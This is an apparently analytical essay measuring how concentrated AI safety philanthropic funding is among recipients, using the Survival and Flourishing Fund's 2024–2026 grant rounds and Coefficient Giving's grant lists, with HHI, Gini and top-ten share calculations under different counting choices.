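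The choice of total also affects recipients' shares. An organisation with a $5 million grant would have 8% of McAleese's total but only 3% of Coefficient's, so it would add seven times as many points to the HHI if McAleese's total were used. Missing recipients are a bigger problem. If the $63.6 million is part of the $168 million, 62% of the money has no recipient in McAleese's data. Even if the ten largest recipients held exactly half of the money he found, their share of the whole could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, depending on how much of the missing money they received.

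Estimates for the whole field differ even more. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023, and estimated that this was about 20 times philanthropic spending on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, four to seven times McAleese's total. Coefficient's $168 million would then be 22–37% of the field's philanthropy, which seems low for a funder that the same article describes as having "a concentrated share" of it. The factor of 20 may be very rough, or the $168 million may leave out a lot of policy work. The quoted phrase also describes concentration among donors rather than recipients.

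### Topics and causes

Barnes also sorted the technical grants by topic and found that 68% of the $28 million, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarking, which test what AI models can do and how they behave. Open Philanthropy later reported that its technical team had spent roughly $25 million in 2024 on better benchmarks for AI agents. This is consistent with Barnes's figure, since he was counting in October.

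When one topic receives 68% of the money, funding is concentrated by topic, which matters to someone worried about neglected research directions. This percentage doesn't measure concentration among recipients, because it would be the same whether the money for benchmarks went to two organisations or to thirty university groups.

The 2025 sorting of SFF's recommendations by cause provides more information about recipients because it covers all 89 organisations in the round. Its author read each organisation's website and assigned one or two cause labels based on the organisation's work over the previous two years. The minimum for a cause includes only organisations that the author was confident worked mainly on it. The maximum adds the full amount for every organisation that had the cause as one of two labels. The best guess is the average of the minimum and maximum.

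| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.17 million | $30.62 million | $29.40 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.25 million | $2.88 million | $2.57 million |
| Other catastrophic risks | $0.03 million | $0.29 million | $0.16 million |
| Various | $1.32 million | $2.89 million | $2.11 million |

AI's share of the $34.2 million was therefore between 82% and 89%. The range is narrow because organisations with two labels received only $2.46 million in total. AI's maximum and minimum totals differ by exactly that amount, so every funded organisation with two labels must have had AI as one of them.

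McAleese counted only 66% of SFF's 2024 money as AI safety. SFF may have moved towards AI, as the 2025 sorting's author believed, but McAleese also used a narrower definition of AI safety.

The range shows how much an unclear cause label could alter a measure of concentration. Suppose the ten largest recipients held 40% of the round's money and all worked only on AI. Their share of the AI money alone would be 45% using the maximum AI total and 49% using the minimum. That four-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty about Open Philanthropy's grants.

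Totals by cause set a weak upper limit on concentration among recipients. Merging recipients into causes raises the HHI, so the effective number of recipients must be at least as large as the effective number of causes, provided each recipient belongs to a single cause. SFF's average figures give 1.3 effective causes, which rules out little except a round in which nearly all the money went to one organisation. Totals by funder set no such limit, because the same organisation can receive money from every funder on the list.

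### A history of the field in 79 grants

A history of AI safety posted on LessWrong in 2026 tabulates 323 events from 2005 to June 2026. Of these, 79 are what the author calls itemised grants, worth $763.6 million in total. They average $9.7 million each, far above the averages in the funders' own lists.

The average is so high because many of the entries aren't single grants. The $144.0 million for SFF is the sum of its annual totals from 2020 to 2025, each covering many recipients. Some of the government entries are announced programme budgets, such as £100 million for what became the UK's AI Security Institute. Government money makes up about $339 million, or 44% of the total, and philanthropic funders account for $415 million.

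For Open Philanthropy, the table lists $176.8 million in itemised grants and $304.5 million in annual totals for 2015 to 2024. The author warns against adding the two figures because they largely cover the same money. Using the annual totals instead of the itemised grants raises Open Philanthropy's share of the philanthropic money from 43% to 56%.

The itemised grants therefore omit at least $127.7 million, or 42% of the annual totals. The omission could be larger, because the itemised grants include $55 million for an AI policy centre at Georgetown University, while some of the annual figures cover only technical safety. Open Philanthropy's public list names the recipients of many more grants than this author collected, so the gap does not show how much Open Philanthropy left undisclosed.

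Annual totals can also hide how much depends on one recipient. Open Philanthropy's giving to technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but a single grant to OpenAI made up $30 million, or 69%, of the 2017 total. A chart of annual totals would make the whole field appear to be growing quickly.

The gap between promises and recorded grants is widest for the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. The history compares about $160 million pledged at the fund's launch with $18.7 million in itemised AI safety grants. The comparison probably exaggerates the shortfall, since the fund also supported other causes. McAleese estimated that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, though he cautioned that some of those grants may never have been paid. Recipients had to return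 many later grants because of the bankruptcy.

A recipient's share depends heavily on which of these sums is the denominator. Redwood Research received $6.6 million from the fund in July 2022. That is 35% of the itemised grants, 21% of McAleese's estimate and 4% of the pledge.

The history divides the funding it records by research topic, and its coverage is uneven here too. It records only $1.04 million of grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and concludes that scientific attention to the subject is about 37 times what its funding would predict. But McAleese's overview lists a $2.6 million grant for interpretability research from Open Philanthropy to EleutherAI, a research group, in November 2023. That grant alone is two and a half times the history's total for the topic, so the claim that interpretability has so little funding isn't reliable.

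None of the history's charts shows how much each organisation received. The author explains that the table names recipients only in a free-text description, so the author could chart money from funder to topic but not from funder to organisation. Extracting the names from 79 descriptions wouldn't take long, but it wouldn't show who received the money in SFF's annual totals or the government budgets, which the table doesn't break down into grants.

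### Why so few analyses count by recipient

*The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* aims to identify the projects most trusted by donors with the best track records. GiveWiki, a site that ranks charitable projects, combined Vipul Naik's donation data with grants from Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and SFF. FAR AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center ranked highest. The ranking can't be converted into shares of funding, since a project with modest gifts from respected donors could outrank one with much more funding.

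Manifund shows the largest grants made by each of its regrantors, such as $200,000 to Forethought, a research organisation. This can help someone find a sympathetic regrantor, but calculating each recipient's share of funding requires data on all the grants. Trace has that data for many funders and lets users search by organisation, but *Announcing Trace* reports only totals and counts.

The only published figure for the share going to the top recipients is based on a total that includes equity investments, such as Anthropic's $580 million round. *Anthropic just raised $580M. Let's talk about the AI safety funding numbers* (2022), a post on the Dataku blog, put the amount that AI safety organisations had raised in 2022 at $1.9 billion, with 87% going to two companies. On those figures, the effective number of recipients was at most 2.6. The blog is a weak source, and its figure reflects investors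 putting most of their money into two companies, so it doesn't show how concentrated donors' grants were.

Recipient figures are probably lacking mainly because most analysts were asking something else. McAleese was writing for people who needed funding and wanted to know whom to ask. Barnes's count could help a funder or researcher find neglected topics. A list of organisations and their shares of funding would have been of limited use for either purpose.

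Recipient figures also take more work to compile. A chart of funders needs only each funder's annual total, not where the money went. Sorting grants by topic takes about a dozen categories, and a misspelled name doesn't affect the result. A table of recipients needs nearly every large grant, with one consistent name for each organisation. The Centre for Effective Altruism didn't need such a table in 2017 because it was adding up the budgets of about 50 organisations, many of them very small. Trace's list of recipients is many times longer.

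## How concentrated is a single grant round?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2025 round is the best place to start because its table is nearly complete. The 88 recommendations in it add up to $34.33 million, the total SFF announced, so no large grant is missing. The shares and indices below come from adding up the fund's tables.

### How the round sets amounts

Twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, read the applications. For each application, a Recommender draws a marginal utility function, a curve showing how valuable the next dollar would be once the applicant has received a given sum. Jaan Tallinn, the only funder that year, draws similar curves for the Recommenders to show how much he values letting each one direct the next dollar. Software uses both sets of curves to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn can then adjust the results.

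The shape of the curves affects how widely the money spreads. Suppose a Recommender has $600,000 to give and values the first $200,000 for group A at 10 points per dollar and anything after that at 4. For group B, the Recommender values the first $300,000 at 6 points per dollar and anything after that at 2. Group A gets $200,000, then B gets $300,000, and the last $100,000 goes to A, so each ends up with $300,000. If A's curve had stayed flat at 10, A would have received all $600,000.

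Six Recommenders worked in the Main Track and three each in the Fairness and Freedom Tracks. The software also created a "Synthetic Mean Recommender" by averaging all the Recommenders' curves with equal weight. An applicant's total is the sum of the amounts it got from the three tracks and this simulated Recommender. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, got $1.53 million from the Main Track, $361,000 from the Freedom Track and $144,000 from the simulated Recommender, for a total of $2.035 million.

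The process is meant to favour applications that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that everyone mildly likes. Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, received a $667,000 recommendation even though at least two Recommenders publicly disowned it.

### The 88 entries

The mean recommendation was $390,000 and the median was $240,500. The smaller half of the 88 entries received 15% of the money, and the Gini coefficient was 0.51. The ten largest entries received 37.7%, compared with 11.4% if all entries had been equal.

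| Entry | Amount | Largest source within the round |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2.04 million | Main Track, 75% |
| AI Policy Institute | $1.64 million | Main Track, 59% |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $1.61 million | Freedom Track, 97% |
| SecureDNA | $1.50 million | Main Track, 95% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1.31 million | Main Track, 95% |
| Palisade Research | $1.13 million | Main Track, 42% |
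| RAND Corporation's technology and security centre | $1.02 million | Freedom Track, 73% |
| PIBBSS, a research fellowship | $1.01 million | Freedom Track, 99% |
| FAR AI | $0.92 million | Simulated Recommender, 74% |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $0.78 million | Simulated Recommender, 51% |

The HHI was 235, which gives an effective number of recipients of 43. The round was quite unequal but didn't depend on any one recipient. No entry had more than 6% of the money, which is about the share that went to the AI Futures Project.

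The advances called Speculation Grants barely change the top-ten share. Seven organisations, none of them in the top ten, had already received more in advances than the round recommended for them, by a total of $0.59 million. Counting what they actually received lowers the top-ten share to 37.1%.

Most of the ten made the list because of money from one track. MIRI, SecureDNA, Lightcone and PIBBSS each got at least 95% of their money from a single track, so a different panel could have produced a very different list. The Freedom Track's three Recommenders directed $13.99 million, far more than the $2–4 million SFF had planned for the track, while the Fairness Track's Recommenders directed only $1.8 million.

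Each track was more concentrated than the round as a whole. The share of money that went to a track's own ten largest recipients was 57% in the Main Track, 50% in the Freedom Track, 88% in the Fairness Track and 70% in the simulated Recommender. This is partly because the Fairness Track funded only 21 entries, but the largest recipients also differed between tracks. Only the AI Policy Institute and Palisade were in the top ten of both the Main and Freedom Tracks. Having several panels seems to have spread the money more widely than any single panel would have.

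### Counting by legal payee

The 88 entries name only 66 legal payees, because many projects use a fiscal sponsor. Lightcone Infrastructure received money for its own work and for four other projects, two of them the research of a single person.

| Entry paid through Lightcone | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 |
| AI Lab Watch | $371,000 |
| Missing Measures | $338,000 |
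| Research led by John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| Research led by David Lorell | $230,000 |
| Total | $2,508,000 |

The total makes Lightcone the largest payee in the round, with 7.3% of the money, although it was only the fifth-largest entry before the merger. This merger alone adds 36 points to the HHI.

Several other payees also have larger totals when their grants are combined. SecureBio received $2.25 million for itself and SecureDNA. The Hack Foundation received $1.78 million, nearly all of it for the AI Policy Institute. Ashgro, a charity that sponsors other people's projects, received $1.61 million for seven projects and its half of a grant shared with MIRI for an eighth. None of the eight projects ranked higher than 20th on its own, but together they make Ashgro the sixth-largest payee. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative received $1.23 million for three projects, and Rethink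 Priorities received $1.09 million for four.

Grouping recipients by payee raises the top-ten share from 37.7% to 48.3% and the HHI from 235 to 334. The effective number of recipients falls from 43 to 30. The Gini coefficient also rises, from 0.51 to 0.54, because merging created some very large payees.

The payee count is right for questions about administration. If Ashgro had trouble with its bank or lost its charitable status, funding for eight projects could have been delayed. An analyst checking SFF's records against tax returns also needs this count.

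The payee is a poor guide to who decides how to spend the money. Sponsored projects usually run their own work, and they often leave their sponsors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of all its rounds shows the AI Futures Project receiving its 2024 money through Epistea, a Czech organisation, and its 2025 money directly. Tarbell and Timaeus also received money through a sponsor in 2024 and directly in 2025, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made the same change in 2026. When a project sets up its own charity, concentration by payee can fall even though the same people are doing the same work with the same amount of money.

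For questions about influence, it would be better to merge only entries under common control. The table doesn't show control, but the names suggest that it is shared by the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, by two projects of the Agent Foundations Field Network, and by two teams at Rethink Priorities. Merging each of these pairs, and also SecureBio with SecureDNA, gives 84 groups and a top-ten share of 41%. The last merger is debatable and accounts for most of the increase. Still, the result is much closer to the count by project than to the count by payee, which suggests that most of the apparent concentration among payees comes from shared paperwork.

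### Leaving out work on other causes

The largest entries in 2025 with no obvious connection to AI safety were SecureDNA ($1.5 million), which screens orders for synthetic DNA, SecureBio ($754,000) and Ovelle Bio ($667,000). Three smaller ones were a longevity campaign called the Vitalism Charity Project, the biotechnology company Panoplia Laboratories, and ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after global disasters. Together the six received $3.23 million.

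Dropping them raises the top-ten share to 39%. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replaces SecureDNA in the top ten with $777,000. This lowers the top ten's combined total, but the round's total falls by a larger percentage.

A stricter definition of AI work would raise the share a bit further. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classes forecasting and mathematics as non-AI causes, and its best guess for AI funding is $29.4 million. The ten largest AI entries would hold 42% of that, assuming all ten count fully as AI. Deciding which borderline organisations count as AI therefore affects the share less than choosing whether to count by project or by payee.

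### Leaving out matching pledges

An organisation that opts for a matching pledge chooses the rate. At 1x, Tallinn gives a dollar for each dollar from outside, up to a maximum, and at 0.25x he gives 25 cents.

Pledges made up more than a quarter of the round. They total $9.71 million in SFF's summary, but the pledges listed by recipient in the same announcement add up to only $8.83 million. The $0.88 million difference is money that SFF first awarded as Speculation Grants and then made conditional. SFF's later list of all its rounds includes some of this money and shows $9.39 million in pledges. The calculations below use that figure because it is the best itemised one.

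Without the pledges, the top-ten share rises only from 38% to 40%, but half of the top ten changes. MIRI drops out because its entire $1.61 million was a pledge. Palisade and PIBBSS, which had only $10,000 and $20,000 in firm money, also drop out, as do FAR AI and Tarbell. Their replacements are the Foundation for American Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, SecureBio, Ovelle Bio and the forecasting site Metaculus. The original ten hold 29% of the firm money. Pledges therefore matter more for identifying the field's biggest recipients than for measuring the top-ten share.

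Some of the pledges were also hard to claim. The Centre for the Governance of AI had a $696,000 pledge at 0.25x, so it needed to raise about $2.8 million to get all of it. FAR AI needed to raise nearly $2.9 million to get its $719,000. The 29 organisations would have had to raise about $15.4 million in total to claim every pledge in the announcement's list. The last deadline was 30 September 2026, but SFF's list doesn't show how much the organisations claimed.

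Subtracting the pledges doesn't show what would have happened without them. The software gave a boost to applicants who chose a pledge, on the grounds that the outside money would also do good. If they had asked for ordinary grants, some might have received less and others the same amount with no conditions.

The table below shows how far each decision changes the results.

| How the 2025 round is counted | Recipients | Top-ten share | HHI | Effective number |
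|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries as listed | 88 | 38% | 235 | 43 |
| Merging entries that may share control | 84 | 41% | 258 | 39 |
| By legal payee | 66 | 48% | 334 | 30 |
| Without the six non-AI entries | 82 | 39% | 252 | 40 |
| Without matching pledges | 87 | 40% | 262 | 38 |
| By payee, without non-AI entries or pledges | 61 | 54% | 400 | 25 |

All the alternatives raise concentration, and together they raise the top-ten share from 38% to 54%. Both figures are accurate, so someone could choose either one to make the round look more or less concentrated. For most questions about who gets to do AI safety work, the relevant share is probably close to 40%.

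### What a bigger budget would have done

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also published simulations of where an extra $5 million or $15 million would have gone, in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The published results leave out small amounts, so the figures for the $15 million scenario add up to $14.2 million.

An extra $15 million would have gone largely to different organisations. The evaluation group METR would have received another $1.21 million, more than twice its original recommendation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund would have received another $840,000. Manifold for Charity, which had received nothing in the round, would have received $780,000. The AI Futures Project, already the largest entry, would have received only $220,000 more.

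When grants are grouped by payee, the ten largest recipients' share of the whole round would have fallen from 48% to 46% with the extra $5 million and to 42% with the extra $15 million. One would expect this if the evaluators think an organisation's first few hundred thousand dollars do more good than its second million.

The simulations reuse the same Recommenders and applications, so they can't show how a bigger fund would distribute money over several years. Organisations that expected more money would ask for more. In the short run, though, the SFF process seems to spread additional money instead of concentrating it on the top recipients.

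### The 2024 and 2026 rounds

SFF used a similar process in 2024, again with twelve Recommenders in three tracks and Tallinn as the funder (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). Some of the Recommenders were different. The 2026 Main Round kept the three tracks but added Dustin Moskovitz's money. Rounds before 2024 are harder to compare because SFF ran two a year from 2020 to 2023.

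| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 Main Round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $19.86 million | $34.33 million | $63.13 million |
| Grants | 80 | 88 | 115 |
| Mean | $248,000 | $390,000 | $549,000 |
| Median | $164,500 | $240,500 | $329,000 |
| Largest share | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Top-ten share | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| Top-ten share by payee | 47% | 48% | 42% |
| Share of the top tenth of grants | 34% | 35% | 38% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
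| HHI | 268 | 235 | 204 |
| Effective number of recipients | 37 | 43 | 49 |

The 2026 figures could still change. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $63.64 million, but the grants on its list total $63.13 million. Speculation Grants that exceeded the final recommendations caused a similar gap in 2025 and may explain much of this one. SFF also changed the payee for one project between two copies of the 2026 list, but this doesn't affect the top ten.

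Whether the rounds became more concentrated depends on the measure. The top-ten share and the HHI fell each year, while the Gini coefficient rose. The number of grants increased by 44% between 2024 and 2026, so ten recipients were a smaller part of the list. Grant sizes became more unequal, and the top tenth of grants took a larger share of the money. SFF therefore relied on a few organisations slightly less than before, but the gap between the largest grant and the typical one grew.

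The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave out more than it had planned in all three rounds. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* estimated $5–15 million for 2024, but the total was nearly $20 million. The estimate for 2026 was $14–28 million, and the total was more than twice the top of that range. The larger totals may have helped to spread the money, as in the 2025 simulations, but the applicants, Recommenders and funders also changed between rounds.

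The second funder clearly made the 2026 round less concentrated. Moskovitz contributed to 70 of the 115 grants, and his ten largest recipients got 47% of his $29 million. Tallinn's ten largest got 42% of his $34 million, including pledges. Moskovitz's largest grant was $3.01 million to Lightcone, and Tallinn's was $2.73 million to Oath Technologies. The ten largest recipients of the two men's combined money got only 35% of it, because their top tens have no organisation in common. Combining the tracks in 2025 had the same effect.

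Counting by payee also changes the top of the 2026 list. The research charity Convergent Research received the grants for both Oath Technologies and Atlas Computing, which total $5.75 million, or 9% of the round. Lightcone, the largest entry at $3.68 million, becomes the second-largest payee. Pledges matter less than in 2025. They fell to 14% of the money, and removing them raises the top-ten share by about one percentage point.

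### One round compared with several

The top ten recipients change a great deal from one round to the next. Over three years, 26 different organisations filled the thirty places. Only Palisade made the top ten in all three years, while Tarbell and Lightcone each made it twice.

Some organisations' recommendations change sharply from year to year. MIRI's was $54,000 in 2024 and $1.61 million in 2025. In 2026 MIRI had no entry of its own, although it was the payee for two other projects. The AI Policy Institute's recommendation rose from $142,000 to $1.64 million, and then it also disappeared from the list. The list doesn't show why an organisation is absent. It may not have applied, it may have had enough money from elsewhere, or the Recommenders may no longer have favoured it.

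The ten largest recipients across the three SFF rounds, with names matched by hand, received 27% of the $117.3 million total. This is well below the top-ten share in any single round, so one year's table exaggerates how much SFF's rounds favour particular organisations over time. Lightcone received the most ($5.5 million), followed by the AI Futures Project ($3.8 million) and Palisade ($3.6 million).

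SFF also gives outside these rounds. In 2024, its Initiative Committee made 28 grants without asking for applications. They totaled $16.6 million, nearly as much as the main round. A $4 million grant to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, made up 24% of the committee's total, and the ten largest recipients got 80%.

Adding the Initiative Committee's grants to the 2024 round raises the top-ten share from 39% to 48%. The Center for AI Safety, its Action Fund and Lightcone each received at least $1 million from the committee as well as a large grant from the round. SFF's list has no committee grants for 2025 or 2026, so the effect of any similar grants on those years' results is unknown.

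## How much of the largest funder's AI money goes to a few recipients?

Three organisations account for about 30% of the money that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. In 2025, ten recipients received at least 32% of the money on its public AI lists, and the ten largest probably received more. Both numbers are rougher than those for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), because the lists omit some of Coefficient's biggest grants, and a few big grants can change any measure of concentration.

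### The public lists

Manifund's counts for Coefficient's two AI-related funds now extend into 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating Transformative AI Fund | 189 grants, $324.3 million | 75 grants, $240.6 million |
| Mean grant | $1.7 million | $3.2 million |
| Global catastrophic risks (GCR) Opportunities Fund | 43 grants, $85.0 million | 13 grants, $46.3 million |
| Mean grant | $2.0 million | $3.6 million |

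A single grant may explain more than half of the rise in the larger fund's mean grant size. Coefficient has announced a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, and Manifund doesn't include it among the announced grants missing from the lists. The grant exceeds the 2026 total of the GCR Opportunities list, so it can't be on that one. If it is on the larger fund's list, it makes up 28% of that fund's money for 2026, and the other 74 grants average $2.3 million.

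Most grants are much smaller than the mean. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* lists ten AI grants from June 2025. They range from $12,545 for a workshop at a machine learning conference to $8.3 million for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The median is about $320,000, and the mean is five times that.

The figures are similar for a longer stretch of the list. Twenty-five grants that Open Philanthropy listed around early 2025 have a mean of $1.18 million and a median of $615,000. (The list gave no amount for one of them, but Open Philanthropy's later version gives $1.65 million.) They went to 20 recipients, with a Gini coefficient of 0.55, the same as in SFF's 2026 round.

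That Gini is almost certainly too low for the whole year, because the 25 grants, none larger than $5.4 million, leave out a $28.7 million grant that the research group FAR.AI received that September. Including it would raise the Gini to 0.71.

### The largest known recipients of 2025

Calculating the exact top-ten share for 2025 would mean matching names across all 232 entries, for instance in Manifund's *Trace*. It is easier to calculate a minimum from the known large grants to ten organisations, because the ten largest recipients must have received at least as much in total as any other ten.

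| Recipient | Known grants | Amount | Share of $409.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | 2 | $35.3 million | 8.6% |
| BlueDot Impact | 1 | $25.6 million | 6.3% |
| MATS Research | 2 | $24.3 million | 5.9% |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 1 | $11.5 million | 2.8% |
| Center for a New American Security | 1 | $8.3 million | 2.0% |
| University of California, Berkeley | 5 | $7.4 million | 1.8% |
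| Centre for the Governance of AI | 3 | $6.2 million | 1.5% |
| University of Oxford | 1 | $5.4 million | 1.3% |
| Epoch AI | 2 | $4.2 million | 1.0% |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 1 | $3.6 million | 0.9% |
| Total | 19 | $131.9 million | 32% |

If 200 recipients had shared the money equally, any ten would have received 5% of it. The shares in the table imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of at least 170, so the effective number of recipients was at most 59.

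Several of the largest amounts come from a copy of Coefficient's list that nobody maintains any more. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records the three-year, $28.7 million grant, and its *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* records another $6.65 million over two years for events and outreach. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records the think tank's money, which also covers two years.

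The copy seems accurate where it can be checked. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* lists $4,132,488, which matches the funder's own list to the dollar. But the site flags its record *MATS Research — General Support*, which lists $23.6 million over two years for a programme that trains AI safety researchers, as having failed a source check. Without that grant, the minimum top-ten share falls from 32% to 27%.

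The total is also uncertain. Longterm Wiki lists the MATS grant and FAR.AI's smaller grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", a label that matches neither of the two funds. BlueDot's grant is for similar work. If neither fund's list includes these three grants, adding them would raise the total by $56 million, and the minimum would be 28%.

Counting Berkeley's five grants as separate projects makes less difference. It lowers the minimum by about one percentage point, because the university's largest project would still be among the ten.

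The real top-ten share was probably well above 32%. The table accounts for 19 grants, which leaves 213 grants worth $277 million. Of Open Philanthropy's 25 grants and Good Ventures' ten, 22 went to recipients outside the table, and those averaged $576,000. If all 213 grants averaged that much, they would total about $123 million. The other $154 million or so must have gone out in larger grants, and some of their recipients would belong in the top ten. This is a rough estimate because the 22 grants aren't a random sample, but a top-ten share of 40% or more would not be surprising.

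Coefficient provided most of FAR.AI's money for the year, but FAR.AI's own account makes it look less dependent on Coefficient than it was. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it thanks "a diverse group of leading organizations" and names five principal supporters. Coefficient's two grants alone total $35.3 million, while SFF recommended $0.92 million. Another supporter, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.

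### The grants missing from the 2026 list

Coefficient Giving says its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. As of September 2026, it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The public lists are far behind these totals. The two funds' lists together include $286.9 million in grants for 2026. Even if all those grants were made in August, the lists would still be missing $65 million of that month's commitments.

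Manifund identifies three missing grants:

- $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that Geoffrey Irving leads
- more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research
- $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety

Slow publication could explain all three omissions. Coefficient approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after its first conversation with him, while grants usually take much longer to appear on the lists. When a funder's giving is growing this fast, a delay of a few months leaves a large part of the year's money off the lists. The grants could also be missing for other reasons, such as another donor paying for part of them.

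Including the missing grants changes the results a lot. The table below starts with the Navigating Transformative AI Fund's public list, then adds those grants, and ends with Coefficient's expected total for the year.

| Money counted for 2026 | Total | Resolution's share | Share of the three missing grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public list only | $240.6 million | 0% | 0% |
| List plus Resolution | $400.6 million | 40% | 40% |
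| List plus all three | $480.6 million | 33% | 50% |
| Coefficient's expected total | $1 billion | 16% | 24% |

The public list omits the year's largest recipient. Adding the three grants makes the fund look extremely concentrated, with half its money going to three recipients and an effective number of recipients of at most 7.5. If Epoch's $68 million is already on the list, four recipients have 64% of the corrected total.

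The corrected list overstates concentration because it adds only the missing grants that Coefficient announced, and funders tend to announce their largest ones. Hundreds of millions of dollars in other grants are probably either missing from the list or were not yet committed. If the whole expected $1 billion is counted, the share of the three added grants falls from 50% to 24%. Analysts who find a large grant missing from a list should therefore also estimate the total of the smaller grants it omits.

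The size of the Redwood grant is not clear from news reports. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put it at $36 million, about half of what Coefficient announced. The announced sum covers two years, so the $36 million may cover only one of them. Using the lower figure reduces the three grants' share of the corrected list only from 50% to 46%.

### How much the top three receive in 2026

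The three largest grants that Coefficient has named for 2026 went to Resolution ($160 million), Redwood ($70 million) and Epoch ($68 million). They total $298 million, or about 30% of $1 billion. This is a rough minimum for the top three recipients' share, because an organisation that Coefficient didn't name might have received more than Redwood or Epoch.

Coefficient called Resolution's grant its largest ever for AI safety, so any three grants up to September totalled at most $480 million, or 48% of $1 billion. This maximum is rough, because a larger grant later in the year, or several large grants to one organisation, could raise it. Coefficient is open to making more grants of this size, since Project Tailwind, its call for founders of new organisations, offers up to $200 million or more at the "scale" stage.

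The 30% depends on several assumptions, which the next table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Top-three share |
|---|---|
| Coefficient commits exactly $1 billion | 30% |
| It commits $1.2 billion | 25% |
| The $1 billion includes $150 million for biosecurity | 35% |
| Epoch's grant isn't part of the $1 billion | 24% |
| Resolution's grant covers three years, and all unnamed grants cover one | 14% |

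The total of "over $1 billion" was still a forecast in September, and the actual figure could be much higher. Manifund says it covers catastrophic risks in general, which would include biosecurity. But in its statement, Coefficient uses the total for its AI work and gives a separate biosecurity figure of more than $150 million for the year so far, so the 35% in the table is less likely to be right.

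Epoch is a borderline case because it mostly studies trends in AI and tests what models can do. Coefficient presents its grant to Epoch as an example of its growing AI work, but doesn't say whether the grant counts as technical safety, security or fieldbuilding. If the grant doesn't count as any of these, the third-largest named grant is Tsimerman's $10 million. The 24% is then a very weak minimum, because other AI organisations probably received more than $10 million.

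The length of the grants affects the share most. The 14% figure spreads the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch over several years, counting $53 million, $35 million and $23 million for 2026, but it counts every other grant in full. This is an extreme case, because many of Coefficient's other large grants also run for two or three years. Spreading those out too would shrink the total and bring the share back towards 30%.

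Coefficient also reported that most of the GCR grants above $20 million it had ever made were in 2026. It had made at least five that large in earlier years: $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, $55 million to CSET in 2019, and the 2025 grants to FAR.AI, BlueDot and MATS. It must therefore have made at least six in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Some may have been for biosecurity, but if all six were for AI, they were worth at least $358 million, or 36% of the expected total.

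### One year or three

A single grant can account for most of a funder's giving in a year, especially when the funder is small. The OpenAI grant made up 69% of Open Philanthropy's technical safety money in 2017, and still 60% of the total for 2016 and 2017 combined, because Open Philanthropy gave so little in 2016. CSET's grant was almost twice what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in an average year between 2015 and 2024, according to the annual totals in the LessWrong history.

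By about May 2025, Open Philanthropy had made more than 320 AI grants worth over $450 million. The OpenAI grant equals less than 7% of that total and the CSET grant about 12%, so neither looks dominant over this longer period. Resolution's grant equals more than a third of the total.

Shorter periods exaggerate concentration even more. The Center for a New American Security received 51% of the money in Good Ventures' ten grants from June 2025, but only 2% of the year's total.

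The next table compares single years with a three-year period. The totals are Coefficient's stated commitments of $351 million for 2025, $1 billion for 2026 and $1.52 billion for 2024 to 2026. The table includes only known grants, so a recipient's true share could be higher.

| Recipient | 2025 | 2026 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, including Timaeus | Under 1% | 16% | 11% |
| Epoch AI | 1% | 7% | 5% |
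| Redwood Research | No known grant | 7% | 5% |
| FAR.AI | 10% | No known grant | 2% |
| BlueDot Impact | 7% | No known amount | 2% |
| MATS Research | 7% | No known grant | 2% |
| Three largest | 24% | 30% | 20% |

The three largest known recipients in 2025 are all different from those in 2026, so the top three's share is lower over the three years combined than in either of those years. SFF's rounds show the same pattern. Coefficient's three-year figure still mostly reflects 2026, because its giving is growing so fast that the expected total for that year is about two-thirds of the money in the whole period. The rise in the top-three share from 24% to 30% is weak evidence that giving became more concentrated, since both figures are minimums.

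Grouping recipients by who controls them now barely changes the totals here. Around early 2025, Open Philanthropy gave $1.56 million for operating expenses to Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution. Adding that grant to Resolution's $160 million raises its total by about 1%.

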